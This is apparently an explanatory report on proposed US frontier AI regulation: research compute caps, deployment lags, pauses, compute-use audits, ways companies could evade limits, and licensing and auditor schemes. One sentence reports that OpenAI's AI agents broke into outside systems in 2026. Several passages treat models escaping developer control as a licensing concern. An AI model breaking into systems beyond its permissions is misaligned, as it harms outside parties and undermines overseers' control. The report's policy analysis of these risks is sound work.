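| Research that improves capabilities | 660,000 | 200,000 |
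| Serving customers | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Other research, such as safety | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

The research figures include a little customer service whose results the company later uses in training.

The company loses 70% of its research compute, but its research slows by less than 70%, because researchers can't make full use of extra chips by running more experiments at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for cuts, the company's research would run at a little over half its former speed.

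A percentage cap also allows more chips for research as a company grows. If this company doubled its stock of chips every year, it would again have 660,000 for research after about 21 months. Even chips bought to serve customers would raise the research allowance, because they increase the total. Research would still be slower than without a cap, but the state would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the number of research chips fixed.

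In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a disaster and want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

A developer may be able to reduce the danger almost as much without cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research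 lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

On those numbers, a minimum share for safety would achieve nearly as much alone as it would combined with a research cap. But this result depends on safety research producing knowledge that reduces the danger, and people who want a long halt doubt that it can do so in time. The company in the example also has only 190,000 chips serving customers, so it could take far fewer chips from that work than from research.

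### Criticisms of SB 27

Lifland and colleagues object most strongly to an exemption for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less. The deployment lag would not apply to these models, so a company could use them for research as soon as it had trained them. The company might also escape the research cap by working only with small models. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model under the threshold to beat the older, larger models that the company could use under a lag of several months.

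Whether the exemption defeats the lag depends on how fast algorithms are improving. At the threefold annual rate in the draft treaty, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match one that took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ nine months earlier, far less than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that xAI used for Grok-3. Small models would have to be improving much faster than that for the exemption to defeat the lag. They may be, now that AI helps with the research and developers can distil small models from large ones. In any case, the exemption has little benefit, even for small developers, because the bill already leaves out any company that spends less than $1 billion. Lifland and colleagues want the legislature to remove or revise it.

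The test for which companies are covered has the same problem. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might escape the cap altogether.

The bill may also come too late. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, a month after the cap would begin, and the other authors expect it later that year. Even an April start would be very fast for a legislature. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would bring a delay of about a year, which they call quite optimistic.

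Some people who welcome other AI legislation have doubts about the cap. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon likes some of the bill but worries about regulating by fractions of compute. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI down before long, but complains that nobody has settled what that means and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. Without an agreed definition, opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. SB 27 gives both sides a text to argue about, but its blanks could cause the same confusion.

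Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. He replies that its meaningful restrictions fall only on those companies, which is a good answer to the claim that the bill would crush startups. The leading companies might still gain, because a cap that slows all of them makes it harder for the second-place company to overtake the leader, and compute that moves from research to customers brings in revenue.

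Congress could make this debate moot by passing a draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that the bill could conflict with some of California's proposals.

### The Sanders–Casar pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Google passed that level in 2023 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the pause would apply to far more than the newest models.

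The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The pause has no fixed end date, and writing rules takes time; RAAIA would have given its agency 30 months to write the deployment rules for its highest tier. A president or Congress could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

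The magazine Reason made a different complaint about the ban on superintelligence, charging in the headline of a November 2026 article that it would criminalise today's AI. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives that charge some support. It defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. Current models already match people on many tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The summary does not specify how broad the range must be or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Stan describes a narrower test, under which the system would have to beat human performance in most domains. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could make a serious case against some existing models, whatever the sponsors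 intended.

The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Reason reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a similar proposal in California, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is part of a package introduced on the same day as SB 27.

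Leicht objects to any pause because a country that stops and later restarts may do so from a worse position. The AI Futures Project proposed a pause in August 2026 as a stopgap until the government could manage something more precise. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers for a time. Officials could enforce this more easily than a partial limit, because they would not have to decide which research was allowed.

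### Amodei's wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The essay outlines a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development more generally.

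The speed limit is a deployment lag like SB 27's, but Amodei suggests that it last 60 to 90 days. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each new model immediately helps build the next, the cycle keeps getting faster. The lag limits its speed and gives evaluators time to find problems before a model can affect its successors.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research stopped completely during each wait and there were six more generations of models to come, 60-day waits would add 360 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could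 greatly reduce the risk, but on these results his wait would add only about a third of a year.

Anthropic has committed to the 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days grossly inadequate. On his assumption of six more generations after recursive self-improvement begins, the waits would total 84 days. Still, a voluntary trial could show whether a company can keep a powerful model away from its own researchers, which a legislature would want to know before requiring 90 days.

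Critics also dispute the plan's optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different objection, calling the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) expect a research cap to slow progress immediately and a deployment lag to matter more in the long term. Once AI systems do most of the research, its speed depends heavily on how good those systems are, so forcing a company to use older ones slows progress more. Lifland and Dean would combine a cap with a lag, as SB 27 does. The AI Futures Project's August proposal suggested a lag of perhaps nine months,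 at least three times as long as Amodei's.

### How an auditor would check

A compute limit can't be enforced if nobody knows how the chips are being used. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off depends on verified records of how a company uses its compute. Even a deployment lag, which doesn't limit compute directly, depends on these records, because a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored chips.

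Dean and Larsen describe how such records could work. A company's software would log every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the person or AI agent that started it. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data.

The company would then convert the compute used on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety. The company would publish the totals and its estimate of the error regularly, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

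An auditor could begin by adding up the chip-hours. A company with a million chips has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logs account for 300 million and idle chips for another 24 million, 12 million are missing, enough to keep about 36,000 chips busy for the whole period. To find them, the auditor could compare the logs with the company's chip purchases, its bills from cloud companies and the electricity used at each data centre.

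Dean and Larsen would also have the company publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research. An outsider would draw them at random, in proportion to the compute each used. If 10% of the compute classified this way had gone to capability research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% had, the chance would be about 45% for one report and about 97% over six. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise a misclassified project from its description, which is difficult.

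Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could defeat their basic method. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% of total compute even against such a company. That error would still matter, because a company that reported using 20% of its compute for research could actually be using 26%, almost a third more.

Checking compliance with a treaty is harder, because each government would suspect the others of hiding chips. New chips are easier to track, since only a few companies make them and each shipment leaves a record. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would use sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They also want chips to contain tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Those devices aren't ready, so inspectors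 would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips.

### Ways to evade the limits

Someone could divide a prohibited training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together without losing speed, they would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. In practice the run would take a good deal longer, because chips in one building exchange data much faster than sites linked over the internet. Buying 1,600 chips might also attract attention. The 16-chip limit therefore makes a secret run slower and riskier but doesn't rule it out, and enforcing the limit depends on somebody noticing that one buyer controls all the sites.

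An easier way for a company to lower its reported research share under SB 27 would be to change which chips it uses for research. Lifland and colleagues note that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 500 chips rated at 1,000 units of computing power and 500 rated at 500, and both types work equally well for its research. If it uses 200 of the higher-rated chips for research, it reports a research share of 27%. If it uses 200 of the lower-rated chips, it reports 13% and gets the same work done. Companies with several types of chip could exploit this more than companies with one. The regulator could remove much of the advantage by setting a standard conversion rate based on how well each chip performs real tasks.

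Companies could also exploit the way projects are classified, because many serve more than one purpose. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning may help researchers monitor the model and also help them train a better one. The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids part of this problem. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety, leaving at most 5% for everything else. With limited exceptions, they would also have to publish all the code and results from the safety share. A company could still disguise capability research as safety work, but its competitors could copy the results. But some safety research, such as work on the flaws in a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish.

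Companies could also let others do the research. A startup that isn't covered by SB 27 could use a leading company's newest model without any wait, and its compute would not count toward that company's cap. Lifland and colleagues mainly worry that the leading company would then obtain the results, perhaps by buying the startup, hiring its staff or licensing its methods. A rule that counted compute used on a covered company's behalf would apply to research the company commissioned, but it would be hard to apply to a startup that did the work first and looked for a buyer later.

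A company could also move the work abroad by renting chips in another country, where Californian auditors might not be able to enter the data centre. Auditors could still find the payments if they had access to the whole corporate group's accounts. Payments by a foreign subsidiary or partner with its own accounts would be harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside their treaty, but no US state could organise such controls.

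### Whether limits at home would help China

The most influential objection in Washington is that a country that limits itself will lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues partly agree. In 2025 they estimated that a US pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before a company in another country did.

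Parrack replies that the American advantage lies more in chips than in US models' lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The US lab could use some of its extra compute for safety and security and still do research as fast as the Chinese lab.

A rough calculation shows the limits of this argument. Suppose the Chinese lab has 100 units of compute and the US lab has 350, and the Chinese lab uses 66 of its units for capability research, the same share as the uncapped company in the earlier example. A 20% cap would leave the US lab 70 units for research, about the same as the Chinese lab, while a 15% cap would leave it 53, about a fifth less. The US lab would still have better models at first, and far more compute for customers. But if it kept to the 15% cap for several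 years, it would probably lose its lead unless its total compute grew faster than the Chinese lab's.

China could also pool its chips in a national project. The United States has nine units of AI compute for every one in China, so five equal American companies would have 1.8 units each. A Chinese project with half the country's compute would have 0.5 units. To match it alone, an American company would need 28% of its compute, more than either cap in the examples would allow. Parrack notes that the United States would still have much more compute left for other uses, including defence. He puts its advantage in remaining compute at 17 to 1, but that assumes only one American project of the same size. If all five companies matched the Chinese project separately, the ratio would be 13 to 1.

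Theft weakens the argument for racing as well as the argument for slowing down. A US lead of a few months matters little if a Chinese company can steal the weights or distil the model. Parrack thinks slower development would give American labs time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese companies would have less to copy if US models advanced more slowly. How much that would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which neither source establishes.

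Parrack also suggests that slower development might lose less time than it seems. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents broke into outside systems, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is possible, but it is a weak basis for policy, because the evidence comes mostly from one company and a research cap does not itself make anyone more careful.

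Supporters of slowing down disagree about how much international agreement they need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. But he would keep restricting China's access to chips during negotiations.

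The compute advantage is a better argument for a moderate research cap than for a long pause. Having nine times as many chips would not keep American research ahead if the law forbade that research. The Sanders–Casar bill would make international agreements a goal of US policy, but its pause would continue until a new department was ready, however long that took. If Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is about right, American negotiators could lose much of their bargaining power before the department was ready.

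## How a licence would be applied for, judged and appealed

Officials can enforce a compute cap by counting chips and hours. A licensing system also requires someone who can judge whether a particular model is safe enough, and the bills differ on who that should be. RAAIA, CAIP's 2024 bill, gives the decision to a new federal agency and describes the procedure in unusual detail. Most of the details here again come from Mowshowitz's reading of the bill.

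### The four permits

A developer whose model reaches RAAIA's high-concern tier needs a separate permit for each stage of its work, and each permit is narrow.

| Permit | What it covers | When the holder must apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | one specific collection of chips | it substantially changes or adds to the chips |
| Training | one system, with its features listed in advance | it adds a feature that the application left out |
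| Weights | one set of weights | it wants to hold a different set |
| Deployment | the final version of a model, for a specific set of users | it substantially changes the model or the users |

Mowshowitz accepted that each stage has its own risks, but he worried about how many applications a company would have to file in ordinary business. The word "feature" is a particular problem. He asked Google's Gemini model to interpret the clause. In its speculative reading, even a new button for clearing the chat history might require a fresh training permit, while a change that made the model faster or more efficient would not. Mowshowitz pointed out that speed and efficiency matter more to safety.

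Suppose the imaginary company with 2,000 rented chips forecasts from the start that its model will pass 80% on one of the bill's benchmarks. The cloud company that owns the chips would presumably apply for the hardware permit, because RAAIA would score applicants for that permit partly on how they vet their customers. The AI company applies for permission to train the model and to hold the weights. If the agency takes its full 60 days to review both requests, training starts on day 60 and ends on day 210. The deployment permit covers only the final version, so the company applies for it after training and gets an answer by day 270. The two 60-day reviews add 120 days to the 150-day training run.

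Developers who qualify for the short fast-track form would pay no fee, and neither would research and open-source projects. Small businesses would get some support. Under RAAIA, the agency would set the fee for everyone else. Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous.

CAIP and its critics disagreed about how much the fast track spares ordinary software. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that RAAIA would regulate harmless systems such as weather models. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts them. That is true of weather models below the bill's thresholds, whose developers have no duties under it. If a weather model somehow met the high-concern test, its developer would still need permits but could apply for them on the short form.

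### What the agency would score

The agency would write a scoring rubric for each kind of permit, using factors that the bill lists:

- **Hardware:** checks on customers, cybersecurity, and protection against physical theft.
- **Training:** the model's maximum intended capabilities and the argument that they are safe, a theory predicting how its capabilities will develop, a plan for stopping if the theory proves wrong, a compute budget and schedule, protection against the model escaping, detection of unauthorised access, and a plan for who in the company and the government will learn what, and when.
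- **Weights:** knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, limits on access, and how dangerous the weights are.
- **Deployment:** evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably behaves as intended) under plausible conditions, plans for tracing, monitoring and shutting it down, controls on where people use it and how they modify it, and the danger that it could speed up AI research, spread by itself or help someone cause a catastrophe.

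Other factors concern the applicant more than the model, such as its plans for liability insurance and for detecting accidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to do what it has promised. The agency could also require precautions such as an outside audit, a test in which hired hackers attack the system, a limit on compute, or insurance. If it did not require a listed precaution, it would have to explain why.

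RAAIA does not fix how much each factor counts or what total earns a permit. Mowshowitz thought the factors were a good start but disliked adding them up. Suppose an applicant for a training permit gets nine points out of ten on seven factors and zero for protection against the model escaping. Its average is 7.9, which would beat a pass mark of seven. No sensible regulator would let that run begin, and requiring every applicant to meet a minimum on escape protection would stop it. Mowshowitz wanted more of the factors to be hard requirements of this kind.

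The agency would update its scoring rules at least once a year and review the high-tier thresholds each September. In the example, 150 days pass between the training permit and the application to deploy. A developer might therefore design its safeguards for one set of rules and face a stricter set when it applied to deploy the finished model.

### The panel and the appeal

For each application, the agency randomly picks three people, whom the bill calls "AI Judges". The judges have 60 days to decide, with help from private technical evaluators. They can approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions.

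Random selection makes it harder for a company to cultivate the officials who will judge it, but it also makes the result partly a matter of luck. Suppose the panel decides by majority, and 40% of the agency's judges would approve a doubtful application. The chance that a random panel approves it is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35.

If the developer could resubmit the same application to a new panel each time, its chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions under a random system. Sending a revised application back to the same judges would remove most of the advantage of resubmitting, but one unsympathetic panel could then block a company until it appealed.

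An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which may reconsider the whole matter from scratch, and then to the courts. Under RAAIA, a judge could set aside a tightened definition or scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

Mowshowitz thought the appeals protected against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst error they can make. In licensing AI models, he argued, the worst error is approving a dangerous one, yet RAAIA gives the extra chances to the developer. He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer appeals. Jules Robins, the other reader of the bill whom he quotes, was more satisfied with the structure. Robins liked that a second agency official, the Deputy Administrator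 for Public Interest, would have legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough, but noted that confidentiality rules could prevent such a challenge.

Reducing the number of appeals would do more harm than good while the scoring rules leave so much to the judges' discretion. A company that loses points for its reputation may have no way except an appeal to find out whether the judges treated it fairly, whereas a company that fails a published requirement knows what it did wrong.

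### Private auditors under RAIA

RAAIA's judges would have used private evaluators as assistants. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, RAIA, would have moved most of the examination out of government, through what the Center called "permitting based on independent private audits". The agency could still have asked for more than the auditor did, so a developer would have had to satisfy both.

The change reduces the agency's work on each model, because the agency checks an audit instead of conducting one. RAIA's $1 billion spending floor probably reduces the workload more, since it leaves only a handful of companies to license. CAIP described the audits in its release as "a second pair of eyes" on the largest systems. Their value depends on whom the auditor works for, which became a central question when Congress took up the idea in 2026.

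Neither of CAIP's bills had got beyond model legislation when the group closed in 2025.

### Four other designs

Members of Congress have introduced three bills that would give the government some control over the release of models, or at least make tests compulsory. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed a review office in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would license auditors instead of models. Sexton's memo for Third Way offers principles and two possible institutions.

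| | Who tests | Standard | Time | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | the developer, with a test the government designs | enough protection against weapons and cyber risks | 90 days | an Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | the Energy Department | the developer must take part | programme starts within 90 days of enactment | nobody, on the test result alone |
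| Third Way memo | CAISI or licensed auditors | whether the model is safe to release | before release, then continuing | CAISI, or whoever Congress gives the power |
| FRONTIER Act | licensed auditors | benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | continuing | the Secretary of Commerce, temporarily |

**The Romney bill** is the closest of the four to a conventional licence. A new office in the Commerce Department would design a test within a year. Developers would run the test and submit the results before releasing any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is either general-purpose or designed for a sensitive field such as biology. The Under Secretary could then open a review, score the results against a standard rubric and prohibit the release.

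The test would measure how far the model raises danger above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. This is a much clearer question than whether a model is safe. But the baseline would presumably include help from models below the threshold. As those improved, a frontier model would add less to what people could already do, so it would pass more easily even if it were just as dangerous as before. The office could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model's tendency to escape its developer's control would not count unless it fell under one of those headings.

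A developer refused a licence would get an explanation and technical feedback. It could ask for another review, which the office would have to finish within 90 days, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also have 90 days. With five days for each notice from the office, a developer that used every step could wait 280 days for a final answer.

Romney's group introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

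Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called for licences in 2023, but their later bill would collect evidence first. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, and could not release the model, even as open source, unless it complied with the Energy Department's testing programme. The department would attack the model with techniques at least as strong as those it expected from real adversaries, arrange independent and blind tests where feasible, and give the developer a formal risk report.

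A developer would have to take part in the programme to release a model, but one that cooperated and received an alarming report could apparently release the model anyway. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible standards and licensing rules, and would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

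This order makes sense if nobody yet knows what a licence should require, but Congress would have to act again before officials could refuse a model for being dangerous. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who warned that testing before release is important but not enough, and urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm afterwards. The bill would not create a permanent reporting system. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

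In the Third Way memo, Sexton calls for a mandatory decision on every frontier model before its public release, and would accept either CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, or private auditors as the decision-maker. CAISI already evaluates models and could consult classified intelligence fairly easily. Private auditors would be further from White House politics, but they would find it harder to get classified information and might approve whatever the companies paying them submit.

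Sexton's August 2026 memo is advice to legislators, not a bill. Under its proposal, a decision to block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, whichever body Congress chose. Companies that defend critical infrastructure could use a new model before the general public. Sexton leaves the test and the deadline to Congress.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Each "very large" developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a federal licence, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer is very large if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion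 on AI development. About five companies probably meet this definition.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an applicant for an auditor's licence to submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, its procedure for correcting deficiencies, and its staff's qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The auditor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, if it stopped being independent, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

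The auditors would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion, and the model fails. No test can reliably distinguish 1% from 10% for an event that has never happened, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions. The standard also lets a company offset more danger with more profit for its customers, a trade-off many people would not accept in aircraft safety.

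An auditor that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and may renew the longer order after a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. RAAIA instead requires the developer to persuade the government before it can proceed.

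Sexton objects that this bill never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. If the auditor finds weak safeguards but no imminent danger, it has no duty to refer the model to the Secretary. However, the assessment is continuous, and the Secretary's power covers models that a company uses only internally, which a single decision at release would miss. The FRONTIER Act is therefore better suited to concerns about what happens inside the laboratories than to concerns about an open-weight release that nobody can recall. It too has not become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts.

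### Vague standards and official favoritism

Critics of ad hoc government control often want a clear list of requirements. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts informal evaluation with an impartial process in which companies know they can distribute a model once they complete a pre-set checklist. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favors more regulation, similarly complains that the Trump administration has been holding back models on "unspecified criteria". RAAIA's rubric is vague, but applicants would at least know which subjects to address.

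But Mowshowitz's worry that developers would game technical rules applies to any checklist, especially when researchers disagree about how to show that a model is aligned. To deal with this, CAIP proposed giving the agency discretion and letting it revise the criteria as knowledge improved. A better compromise would be to set minimum requirements for what engineers already understand, such as guarding weights against theft or halting a training run, and leave the rest to the agency's judgment. Applicants would then know most of what they needed to do, although the decision on alignment would still be the hardest to predict.

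Mowshowitz thought an agency that scored applicants' reputations with that much discretion could deny a permit to Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. RAAIA offers some protection. The agency's senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules address bribery and the revolving door between government and industry. They would do little about a president who wanted a particular company to fail, because the president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation.

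ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, led by several commissioners. It is harder for one administration to fill a panel than a single post, and a company would have to win over more than one person. But the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so a president may now be able to dismiss commissioners who refuse to cooperate. The Romney bill would require written explanations and annual statistics on the outcomes of reviews. These requirements are modest, but they would at least help outsiders notice if one company kept losing.

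### Auditors that depend on their clients

Licensing private auditors gives politicians less influence over the judgment but gives the companies more. LawAI objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay the auditors who certify them, so an auditor could lose business by being strict.

The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke auditors' licences is meant to balance this. Suppose an auditor expects $100 million in future fees from its only client. If a lenient report carries a 2% chance of a failure that leads to the auditor losing its licence, the expected loss is $2 million. If a strict report carries a 5% chance that the client will leave, the expected loss is $5 million, so the auditor does better by being lenient. For an auditor with five such clients, the expected loss from leniency would rise to $10 million, and strictness would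 be the better choice. With only about five very large developers in the market, few auditors are likely to have that many such clients.

Congress could weaken the client's influence over its auditor by having the government assign auditors or by making them difficult to dismiss. The bill relies instead on conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report on auditors' independence, written by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. LawAI would replace the auditors' role with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. This creates a stronger incentive to assess the risk of ordinary accidents accurately, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, since its losses can't exceed its capital however many people die.

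States have been more cautious about private auditors. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, but the bill failed this session. Connecticut enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut's pilot could show whether auditors ever refuse to certify the companies that pay them, although its results may come too late for the present Congress to use.

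### Staff and money

Any of these systems needs staff who understand frontier models, and the companies building the models pay such people very well. RAAIA would let its agency hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many jobs. But its ban on recent laboratory employees in senior posts would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates, and Mowshowitz worried that it was too harsh.

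The Romney bill authorised $50 million and up to 50 staff hired outside the normal civil service rules. It also required eight named agencies to lend at least one employee each for a year or more, and the office needed expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. If 30 models a year crossed the bill's threshold, the budget would be about $1.7 million per model. That might be enough to check developers' own results, but it would not pay for many long government tests.

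CAISI currently has much less, at $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. That estimate does not cover examining licence applications. Sexton calls for at least $100 million, the figure in an earlier draft of the House legislation.

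*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and drops the $100 million a year for three years that the earlier draft authorised. The earlier draft also gave officials special authority to hire technical experts. The post notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and expresses doubt that CAISI will function well soon or that a new office would do better.

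The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, thinks a market for licensed auditors would attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. It probably would, because private firms can pay more than the government. But the Under Secretary would still need experts to decide whether an auditor's methods are adequate. The bill lets the office convene expert panels for advice, which could help it license a few auditors. The panels would help less if several auditors reported alarming findings at once.

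A new agency would also have to start from nothing. Mowshowitz asked someone experienced in getting political projects done to read RAAIA, and that reader's biggest objection was that CAIP should have put the work inside an existing agency. The Energy Department, for instance, already has supercomputers and long experience of classified weapons research. Mowshowitz considered the question open, because a new agency might move faster and attract better people than an old one with its own habits.

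### Delay and repeated permits

An agency's workload depends on the number of models and the number of permits each one needs. If 30 new models a year reach RAAIA's high-concern tier and each needs all four permits, the agency receives 120 applications a year. If each application takes 60 days, about 20 are open at any time. With three judges on each panel, those 20 applications fill 60 panel places, so the agency needs 20 judges if each can handle three cases at once.

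If each developer also makes two substantial changes a year that require new training, weights and deployment permits, the total rises to 300 applications, and the agency needs about 49 judges for the same 30 models. A broad definition of "feature" could therefore overwhelm the agency even if the number of frontier companies never grew. RAAIA allows that the agency may lack the capacity to meet its deadline, which reminded Mowshowitz of the backlogs in the US immigration system.

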